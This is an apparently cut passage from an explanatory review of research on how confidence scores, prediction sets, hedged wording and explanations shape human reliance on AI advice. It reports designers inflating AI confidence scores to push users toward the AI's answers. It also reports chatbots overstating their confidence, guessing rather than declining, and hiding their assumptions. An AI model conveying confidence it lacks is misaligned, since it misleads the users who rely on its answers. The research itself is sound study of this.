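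Reversed scores were the hardest to learn from, because people had to learn that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% never learned to do much better than chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. According to the fitted model, these people ended up ignoring the scores (w was close to zero) rather than continuing to believe them, while the successful learners came to interpret them in reverse (w was negative).

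These results look much more hopeful than those from Li and colleagues' study with city photographs, but the task was much easier to learn. The scores separated right answers from wrong so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Participants also had 50 rounds of immediate feedback and no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. If the scores were only slightly too high and the cases were hard, people would need far more than 50 cases to notice.

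### Making the AI overconfident on purpose

If people give an AI's advice too little weight, inflating its confidence scores might bring them closer to the right weight. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this with four tasks, each with two possible answers. Participants identified the period of a painting or the city in a photograph, detected sarcasm in online comments, or guessed people's incomes. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, which was roughly calibrated.

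The researchers first collected thousands of decisions and trained a model to predict how people respond to advice. In about half the cases people did not adjust their answer at all. Next they looked for the change to the confidence scores that would make people's final answers most accurate, according to the model. They allowed changes of the form

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

where A is the log odds of the AI's original confidence in its answer. A larger α stretches the scores, and β sets a minimum. With α at 1 and β at 0 the scores stay as they were, while with β at 1 no answer shows less than 73% confidence. The change never alters the answer itself. The best version had a high minimum, so even answers that were close to a coin flip appeared fairly confident.

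Vodrahalli and colleagues then gave new participants either the original or the inflated scores, with 50 people on each task. Final accuracy improved more with the inflated scores on nearly all the tasks. In a further test in Britain, the inflated scores raised accuracy, compared with the original scores, by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

The gains were largest where the AI was most accurate, and the table shows why. When there are two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, one of them is right. Inflated scores make people switch to the AI's answer more often, which helps if the AI is right in most disagreements. The table assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and that the extra switches are spread evenly over right and wrong advice. Its first two rows use the accuracies for paintings and incomes, and the third row is invented.

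| AI alone | Person alone | AI right when they disagree | Net gain from 10 extra switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 84% | +6.7 right answers |
| 78% | 70% | 60% | +2.1 right answers |
| 60% | 70% | 39% | −2.2 right answers |

People could make all of these gains just by following the AI more often, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the AI were less accurate than its users, the same push to follow it would do harm. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, the predicted gain was 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate but only 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. This helps to explain why overconfidence was harmful in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was only about five points more accurate than people alone. Even when an AI is very accurate, inflated scores hide which answers are doubtful, and a person's own judgment is most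 useful on those answers.

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. Their participants got no feedback during the task. People who got feedback would probably learn to discount the inflated scores, as Li and Steyvers' participants did, and they might trust the AI less than before after seeing it make a few mistakes with high confidence.

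Nizri and colleagues tested a related idea based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat very likely events as less likely than they are and very unlikely events as more likely. If people respond to "90%" as though it meant 80%, a designer could display 90% when the true figure is 80%. Scores adjusted in this way brought people's decisions closer to the forecasts than calibrated scores did, for both rain and loans, but this doesn't show that the decisions were better.

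### Scores that fit the user's own confidence

Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez have a different objection to calibrated scores. They argue that a score can be perfectly calibrated and still be impossible to use well, because calibration takes no account of what the user already thinks. Suppose a doctor sees 400 patients and suspects a disease in half of them. An AI gives each patient a 40% or a 60% chance of having it. This invented table shows how many patients in each group of 100 really have the disease:

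| | AI's score is 40% | AI's score is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor does not suspect the disease | 5 | 80 |
| Doctor suspects the disease | 75 | 40 |

The AI is calibrated: 80 of the 200 patients with a score of 40% have the disease, as do 120 of the 200 with a score of 60%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since the disease is more common among patients the doctor suspects have it. But among those patients, a higher score means the disease is less likely. This could happen if old scars on X-rays often mislead both the doctor and the AI, while a doctor who is suspicious despite a low score has noticed symptoms that the AI can't detect.

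The doctor would make the most correct decisions, 310 out of 400, by treating suspected patients when the score is low and not treating them when it is high. Nobody would use a score that way without being told to. A doctor who becomes more willing to treat as the score or the suspicion rises can get at most 290 right.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call scores aligned if, whenever both the person and the AI are at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, the outcome is at least as common in the first group. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule. In the example it is 40 points, because among patients with a score of 60%, 80% of unsuspected patients and 40% of suspected patients have the disease.

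*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) used a card game with 703 people to test whether alignment affects real decisions. Of these, 302 only supplied data for adjusting the scores. In each round, the computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and gave their confidence. They then saw the AI's calibrated estimate and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, the sample contained too many red cards when the AI had overestimated the share of red, and too few when it had underestimated it. People's impressions were therefore wrong in the same direction as the AI's estimate.

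When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it than those in the least aligned group. But the groups also saw different samples of cards, so this does not show that better scores would have the same effect. The theory doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the best accuracy a sensible user could reach was almost the same in every group.

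The fairer test is a fourth group, which saw the same misleading samples as the least aligned group but with adjusted scores. The researchers had recalibrated the AI's estimates separately for people whose own confidence was very low, low, high or very high. The maximum alignment error was 12 points in this group, down from 20 in the least aligned group. People in the fourth group were also about 2 points more likely to end with the best guess. This held whether or not they had started with it, although the evidence was weak for those who had started with the wrong guess. Realigning the scores seems to help, but so far only slightly.

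Alignment may matter more for people who use the same AI for a long time. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove that alignment makes the best way of using an AI easier to learn. Suppose a person has four levels of confidence and the AI gives 12 different scores. Without alignment, the person may have to learn separately what to do for each of the 48 combinations. If alignment is perfect, they only have to learn how high the AI's score must be to act on it at each of their four confidence levels.

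The proof measures regret, the total loss compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. If H is the number of levels of human confidence, B the number of AI scores and T the number of decisions, regret in the worst case grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a suitable learning method can keep regret to about √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on the number of AI scores. In simulations with data from the card game and from Vodrahalli and colleagues' earlier work, a method that assumed perfect alignment could learn faster even when alignment was imperfect. But the learner in these simulations was an algorithm that received the right answer after every decision, and nobody has yet shown that people also learn faster.

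Realigned scores also require users to state their own confidence before seeing the AI's score. The software in the card game chose which score to display based on the participant's stated confidence, so a hospital using such scores would have to ask its doctors for a judgment before showing them the AI's.

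## Showing a set of possible answers instead of one

A low confidence score shows that the model's answer is doubtful, but not what the right answer might be. A prediction set lists one or more possible answers, and a longer list signals more doubt. For a sharp photograph of a dog, the set might contain only "dog", while for a blurred one it might contain "dog", "wolf" and "coyote". *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that when several answers fit the available information, a set may also make this clearer than one answer with a score would. And it may anchor people less, because they have to choose among answers rather than accept or reject a single one.

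Designers usually decide which answers to include by using conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed over several decades. The designer chooses the coverage, which is how often the sets should contain the right answer, and the method makes the sets large enough to achieve it.

### How the method builds a set

The designer starts with a trained model and some held-out examples, which the model has not seen but whose right answers are known. Each example gets a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly. The designer sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

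(n + 1) × coverage, rounded up

as the threshold. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose own score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a designer has nine held-out photographs and wants 80% coverage. The model gave their right labels probabilities of 96%, 91%, 85%, 78%, 66%, 52%, 37%, 20% and 4%, so the scores run from 0.04 to 0.96. The position is 10 × 0.8, or 8, and the eighth score is 0.80. A set therefore includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. Here are the sets for three new photographs:

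| | Dog | Wolf | Coyote | Fox | Cat | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | 94% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1% | dog |
| Photo 2 | 48% | 37% | 8% | 6% | 1% | dog, wolf |
| Photo 3 | 27% | 25% | 24% | 21% | 3% | dog, wolf, coyote, fox |

This works because, for a new photograph of the same kind, the right label's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places among the nine held-out scores. In eight of those places, it is no higher than the threshold. This holds even if the model is overconfident, because the argument doesn't depend on accurate probabilities, though a poor model produces longer sets.

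### What the guarantee leaves out

The 80% is an average over new cases and over the different sets of held-out examples the designer might have drawn. With only nine examples, the threshold could easily be too high or too low, so real applications use hundreds or thousands.

The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular case. If 70 of 100 photographs are clear and 30 are blurred, the sets could contain the right label for 66 of the clear ones and 14 of the blurred ones. Coverage is then 80% overall but 47% for the blurred photographs, where people most need help. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that the guarantee can't be extended to each case without assumptions about the data.

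Designers can instead aim for equal coverage across groups of people, but this can backfire. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports experiments in which sets usually improved decisions more for some groups than for others, and equalizing coverage widened the gap. A likely reason is that the method has to list more answers for groups on which the model is weak, and longer lists are less useful.

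The guarantee also fails if new cases differ from the held-out ones, as they might when a hospital replaces its scanners. Even when it holds, it doesn't establish how people should use a set. "Dog, wolf" might mean that the model gave the two labels almost equal probability or that it strongly favoured one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* calls the best use of a set "underdefined" because a set alone, unlike a calibrated probability, doesn't show people how much weight to give an answer.

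### Conformal sets and three-answer lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with lists of the model's three most likely answers, which tests whether any shortlist would help as much. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: recognizing objects in photographs that appeared for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, or classifying a name in a sentence (as a company or a politician, for example). On each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw three answers and 50 saw a conformal set.

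The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, and they told participants how often that was. Participants could still choose an unlisted answer, and they learned the right answer after each trial.

| Task | Coverage of conformal sets | Average set size | Advantage over three-answer lists | Accuracy of model's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 83% |
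| Emotions | 92% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Names | 98% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 91% |

The advantage is the difference in people's accuracy, measured in standard deviations. It was statistically significant on all three tasks. On emotions, people were right 59% of the time with conformal sets and 55% with three-answer lists. The sets had no consistent effect on speed. People who saw them were significantly faster on names, but on emotions the group without help was fastest on average.

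Conformal sets helped most when they contained only one answer. Such a set is a single prediction with a sign that the model is confident, so much of the benefit may have come from that sign rather than from seeing alternatives. No group saw a single answer with a confidence percentage, so the experiment doesn't show that sets work better than percentages.

On the object task, people chose an answer from the conformal set 95% of the time, and the set contained the right answer 94% of the time. They chose from the three-answer lists slightly more often than those lists contained the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying size of the conformal sets helped people see when to trust them. But the overall rate can't show this, because people may have rejected sets that contained the right answer and chosen from sets that didn't.

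People shown conformal sets were still less accurate than the model's top answer on the emotion and name tasks. On the object task, people were more accurate than the model even without help.

### Photographs unlike the held-out examples

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested what happens when the guarantee no longer applies. Six hundred people each labeled 16 photographs, using a search tool to choose from 1,000 labels. Four photographs were ordinary. The researchers had degraded the other twelve with heavy blur, snow or frost, none of which appeared in the held-out examples.

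A quarter of the participants got no advice. The others saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set, which showed no probabilities and was designed to contain the correct answer 95% of the time. Everyone could choose a label the AI had not suggested. The table shows accuracy for four kinds of photograph, where "easy" and "hard" refer to how well the model did.

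| Photographs | Average set size | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Degraded, easy | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Degraded, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Degraded, hard, longer sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On hard ordinary photographs, conformal sets of about eight labels seemed to help, although the estimates were imprecise. When the sets averaged about 50 labels, people who used them were right only 53% of the time. On easy photographs, the sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. On easy degraded photographs, both the sets and the top-ten lists always contained the right label, but people did better with the lists. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues think the probabilities shown in the lists may have helped people choose.

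The hard degraded photographs offer some evidence about anchoring. The model's top answer was right for only one of these 20 photographs, and people who saw the top answer did worse than people with no advice. Those with no advice were right 24% of the time on the photographs with shorter sets and 52% of the time on those with longer sets. People who saw conformal sets did not do worse than people with no advice, but they did better only on the photographs with shorter sets.

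However, a list doesn't protect people merely by offering alternatives. On the photographs with longer sets, the top-ten list did even more harm than the single answer. It contained the right label for only two of the ten photographs, while the conformal sets contained it for nine. The conformal sets did so by growing very long, which wasn't guaranteed to happen. Each group had only ten photographs, so a few unusual ones could have changed the results.

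Across all the photographs, people were right 41% of the time with no advice, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets. The study took about 20 minutes on average, and slightly longer for people who saw top-ten lists or sets. People said they would pay $1.70 to use the top answer again, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for the sets, so they didn't see the sets as a clear improvement.

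### Cardiologists reading heart traces

Doctors are used to weighing several possible diagnoses, so sets may suit them better. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave 62 cardiologists either one suggested reading of an electrocardiogram or a set of possible readings. Those who saw sets were more accurate. The advantage was 0.53 standard deviations in complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience.

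The researchers simulated the AI, so the result shows how sets can help when their contents are suitable. A real model's sets may be less helpful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably contained the right class, but they often included unlikely ones too. A doctor would have to spend time ruling those out, or might choose one of them.

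### Forbidding answers outside the set

In Cresswell's and Zhang's experiments, people could reject the whole set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether people would do better if they had to choose from it. In the study, 2,751 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, giving 194,407 answers. People working alone were right 76% of the time and the model 85%. The strict version of the system made people choose from the set, while the lenient version also let them select "Other" and then pick any category.

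People were more accurate with the strict version at every level of coverage that gave competitive results. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by comparing two kinds of case in the lenient version. In some, people found the right answer even though the set omitted it, and in others, they gave a wrong answer even though the set contained the right one. The second kind was more common, but it includes people who picked a wrong answer from inside the set. The strict version would not have prevented those errors, so the second count overstates how many errors the restriction could prevent. The measured difference in accuracy doesn't depend on this explanation.

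The break-even condition applies here too. Suppose the sets contain the right answer in 950 of 1,000 cases. In 57 of those 950, people who are free to answer outside the set do so and are wrong. If they had to choose from the set, they would get 46 of the 57 right. In the other 50 cases, people who are free to answer outside the set find the right answer 20 times. The restriction therefore gains 46 right answers and loses 20. If the sets contained the right answer in only 800 cases and people left the set and found right answers at the same rates, the restriction would gain about 39 and lose 80.

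Higher coverage makes the set less likely to leave out the right label, but it also makes the sets longer and the choice harder. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez find the best compromise by trying different thresholds on users. With m held-out examples there are m thresholds to compare, but one answer can provide information about many of them. If someone picks the right label from a long set, the method assumes that they would also have picked it from any shorter set that contained it. With this assumption, the bound on how much accuracy the search loses grows with √(log m) instead of √m.

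The same approach can work for a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a wildfire by choosing one burning square at a time. An AI rated the squares, and players could choose only squares rated close enough to the best one. These sets had no coverage guarantee. Scores were based on how many squares caught fire. With the best cut-off, players scored about 30% better than unrestricted players and 2.3% better than the AI alone.

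Letting the AI play alone could therefore have produced most of the improvement over unrestricted players. The researchers also chose the best cut-off using the same games in which they measured its benefit, which probably makes the small advantage over the AI look larger than it is. They acknowledge that a toy game may not represent real decisions.

The main objection to restricting people is that it improves accuracy by taking away their discretion. They don't get better at recognizing a bad set, and they couldn't act on it if they did. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measure the cost as the share of cases that a person would get right alone but wrong with the system:

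harm = P(person is right alone and the set omits the right answer)

In the example with 950 good sets, if people working alone would also get 20 of the other 50 cases right, the harm is 2%. Designers can estimate this before anyone uses the system, because they only need people's unaided answers. But the formula assumes that shortening a list never makes someone miss a right answer that is still on it. Nobody can check this directly, since the same person can't make the same decision with both the longer and the shorter list under identical conditions. A weaker assumption, which experiments can test, gives only a range for the harm. Designers can set a limit on the harm, but in data from two experiments, less harm came with lower accuracy.

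Restricting people to the listed answers is easiest to defend in routine work such as labelling photographs, where average accuracy matters most and designers can keep checking the coverage. It is harder to defend in medicine, where doctors are kept involved partly to catch the system's mistakes. A doctor who recognizes a disease that isn't on the list must be free to diagnose it, especially if the patient is unlike those in the held-out data.

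*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a method that gives people more control over what the set contains. The person first lists the answers they consider possible. The AI then revises the list, with safeguards to limit how often it removes a right answer the person had included, and someone still has to choose from the final list.

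## Chatbots that say how sure they are

Chatbots answer in fluent prose, usually without a confidence score, so people have to judge from the writing how reliable the answer is. The underlying language model carries some information about its own uncertainty, but the text may not convey it.

### Three signs of a model's confidence

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and researchers can read its confidence from these probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. Free answers are harder because the same fact can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability. Researchers can give the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true". They can also ask the question several times and see how often the answers agree.

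The other two signs are in the text. A user can ask the chatbot for a number, such as "80% sure", or look for hedges like "I think" or "I'm not certain".

These signs of confidence can disagree. In an example from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same correct answer to a question each time, which suggests high confidence, but its wording included "not completely confident". Stated numbers, by contrast, often overstate confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, however good or bad their explanations were. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than their internal probabilities did, after correction for miscalibration.

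### What users infer from the usual wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this internal confidence models convey to users. The study tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini on trivia questions. All three are now old models. The researchers chose questions from across the range of internal confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

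Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as the difference between the users' calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the users' confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

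| | Model's internal confidence | Users, usual explanations | Users, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
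| Discrimination, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at spotting wrong answers, although the models' own probabilities would have been a fairly good guide. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The researchers also varied the length. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while some answers gave no reasons. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling which were right. They seem to have taken length as a sign of quality.

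The last column of the table comes from this second experiment, but no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Each answer appeared with all three wordings, and different participants saw different ones. Afterwards the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the figures for GPT-3.5 (a calibration error of 20.3 points and discrimination of 0.65) were still better than with the usual explanations.

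Matched wording therefore seems to help people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but it didn't improve their decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As in Zhang and colleagues' income task, people could recognize doubtful answers but could not improve on them.

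### "I'm not sure, but"

People react strongly to how confident an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on answers introduced by different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". Even small changes in wording may matter, since people relied on 84% of answers that began "I'm pretty confident it's".

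In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedged AI answers on people who could check them. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI help. The others saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had produced in July 2023, so the study tested an old system. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

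One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. In the other two, half the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. The hedges were in the first person for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and impersonal for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – |
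| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |

The group that saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often than the group that saw none, and was significantly more accurate. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of words matters. Participants did interpret the two wordings somewhat differently, with 21% of the first-person group attributing the uncertainty to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. But the two groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so it isn't clear that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

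The people without AI, almost all of whom searched the internet, did at least as well as any other group and spent about half a minute less on each question than those who saw unhedged answers. With an AI that was wrong half the time, hedges could at best undo the harm its advice caused.

Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. Here are their estimates, with d′, the measure of discrimination, calculated from them:

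| Group and answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 89% | 67% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answer | 92% | 56% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89% | 48% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answer | 95% | 67% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83% | 52% | 0.91 |

A hedge made people less likely to follow an answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not clearly help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge could hardly have helped with this directly, but it could prompt people to check the answer. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

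The higher accuracy of the first-person group is harder to explain. Its members were right about as often when the AI's answer was unhedged (74%) as when it was hedged (76%). People who never saw a hedge were right less often (64%). Perhaps seeing some hedges made the first-person group more careful with every answer. These figures come from separate statistical models and only eight questions, so they are weak evidence for this explanation.

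Such hedges would lower accuracy if the AI were better. An impersonal hedge reduced how often people followed wrong answers by 15 points and right answers by 12. By the break-even condition, adding it to answers at random lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, which reduced the following of wrong answers by 8 points and of right answers by only 3, that threshold is about 74%.

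### Hedges in the wrong places

Real chatbots' hedges may be only slightly more informative than random ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models that weren't asked to hedge did so on 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. A user who rejected every hedged answer would therefore still accept three quarters of the errors. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. On the scale used in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the hedges scored 0.56 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which is close to chance.

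The models did especially badly on questions that left out something essential, such as which person or place the user meant. They often guessed at the missing detail and answered anyway. Only 6% of these answers mentioned the gap or stated the model's assumption. Wrong answers to incomplete questions included hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete ones.

If people reacted to these hedges as Kim and colleagues' participants reacted to first-person ones, the hedges would raise accuracy for any model that is right less than about 86% of the time, instead of only for those right less than 74% of the time. But the gain would be tiny, at less than one percentage point for the models in *Wrong with Confidence*, which were right on about 56% of the questions they answered.

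A model can also decline to answer, which leaves the user with no wrong advice to follow. Leading models differ greatly in how often they decline when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

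Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. With a guessing rate of 59%, the first answers 236 of the remaining 400 wrongly, so 72% of the answers it gives are right. With a rate of 4%, the second gives only 16 wrong answers, so 97% of its answers are right. Someone who believes every answer is much safer with the second model, though it leaves 384 questions unanswered, compared with 164 for the first. The guessing rate doesn't measure overall quality, since a model that never answered anything would have the best possible rate, 0%.

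### Scores and explanations beside the text

If hedges are poor guides, a chatbot could also show a numerical confidence score. *AI, Take the Wheel* tested this in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions that teams answered jointly, they first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The teams' accuracy rose from 43% to 82%, while an AI picked at random from the two was right 59% of the time.

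The confidence scores contributed little to this success. In recordings of their discussions, teams that revised an answer cited agreement between the AIs in 55% of cases, their own knowledge in 35% and a confidence score in only 2%. When teams relied on the scores, they were right 52% of the time, although this figure is based on few decisions.

Ignoring the scores was sensible because different systems' scores weren't comparable. When asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. The explanations could also mislead. Coherent reasoning was one of the best signs that an AI's answer was right, but the teams' choices depended more on surface features, such as quotations and wording similar to the question's.

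People might use a confidence score better if they knew the reasons for it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, one of which was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also read why the AI was certain or uncertain, for example because one document contradicted the claim. A second group read an ordinary justification of the verdict, and a third got no explanation.

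| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 |
| Justification of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 0.98 |

The explanations of uncertainty made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. All three groups were almost equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, probably mostly because of the documents, which participants named as their most useful source. Explanations may have reduced checking, since 83% of people without one opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The certainty score did affect people's choices. They used 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that verdicts with high certainty were no more likely to be right.

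Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment of November 2026 also tested written explanations. People followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 62% of decisions with the AI's overall advice alone and in 64% with explanations. The groups differed in how often they followed the AI but not in how well they told right advice from wrong, as with the separate assessments of photographs and specifications.

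### Why confident answers are popular

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, which is a drawback for the company that offers the chatbot. One complained that it was "very non-committal". But this group's accuracy also improved most, so a developer who judged the wording by user satisfaction would have rejected the version that helped them.

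Training may favour confident wording for a similar reason. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that raters prefer long, detailed explanations, which then sound more convincing than they should. Another possible cause they suggest is that a model that has already written an answer may continue with whatever text best fits it, which would usually be an argument in its favour. They tested neither idea. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites other work that found models prioritise helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

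In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found that people rated a chatbot's answers as more accurate when they were labelled as confident. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of an answer about caring for a plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and some wrong, and many carried a label of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated answers labelled as confident 3.77 on average and the others 3.62. Average ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly the same amount, so the arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

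People also disagree about what such labels mean. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Someone who reads "85% confident" this way will rely on the answer too much, even if the number is perfectly calibrated.

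The participants in the main experiment then learned whether the answer was right. Trust in the chatbot fell sharply when the answer was wrong, and somewhat more if it had been marked as confident. Warren, Eser and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious labels may be safer. But people who saw high confidence had trusted the chatbot more to begin with, so a bigger fall doesn't mean they ended up trusting it less. Outside an experiment, many users never find out that an answer was wrong, so their extra trust in a chatbot that sounds confident remains.

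## The meal-replacement experiment that introduced cognitive forcing to AI advice

Confidence scores, prediction sets and hedges give people more information about the AI's advice, but they only help people who stop to use them. Cognitive forcing, which comes from medicine, tries to make people stop. About 10–15% of diagnoses are wrong, and three quarters of those errors have cognitive causes, according to surveys cited in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Medical schools can use courses and simulations to warn students about biased thinking in advance, while a forcing step acts during the decision. For example, a doctor who suspects indigestion might have to rule out a heart attack before recording the diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

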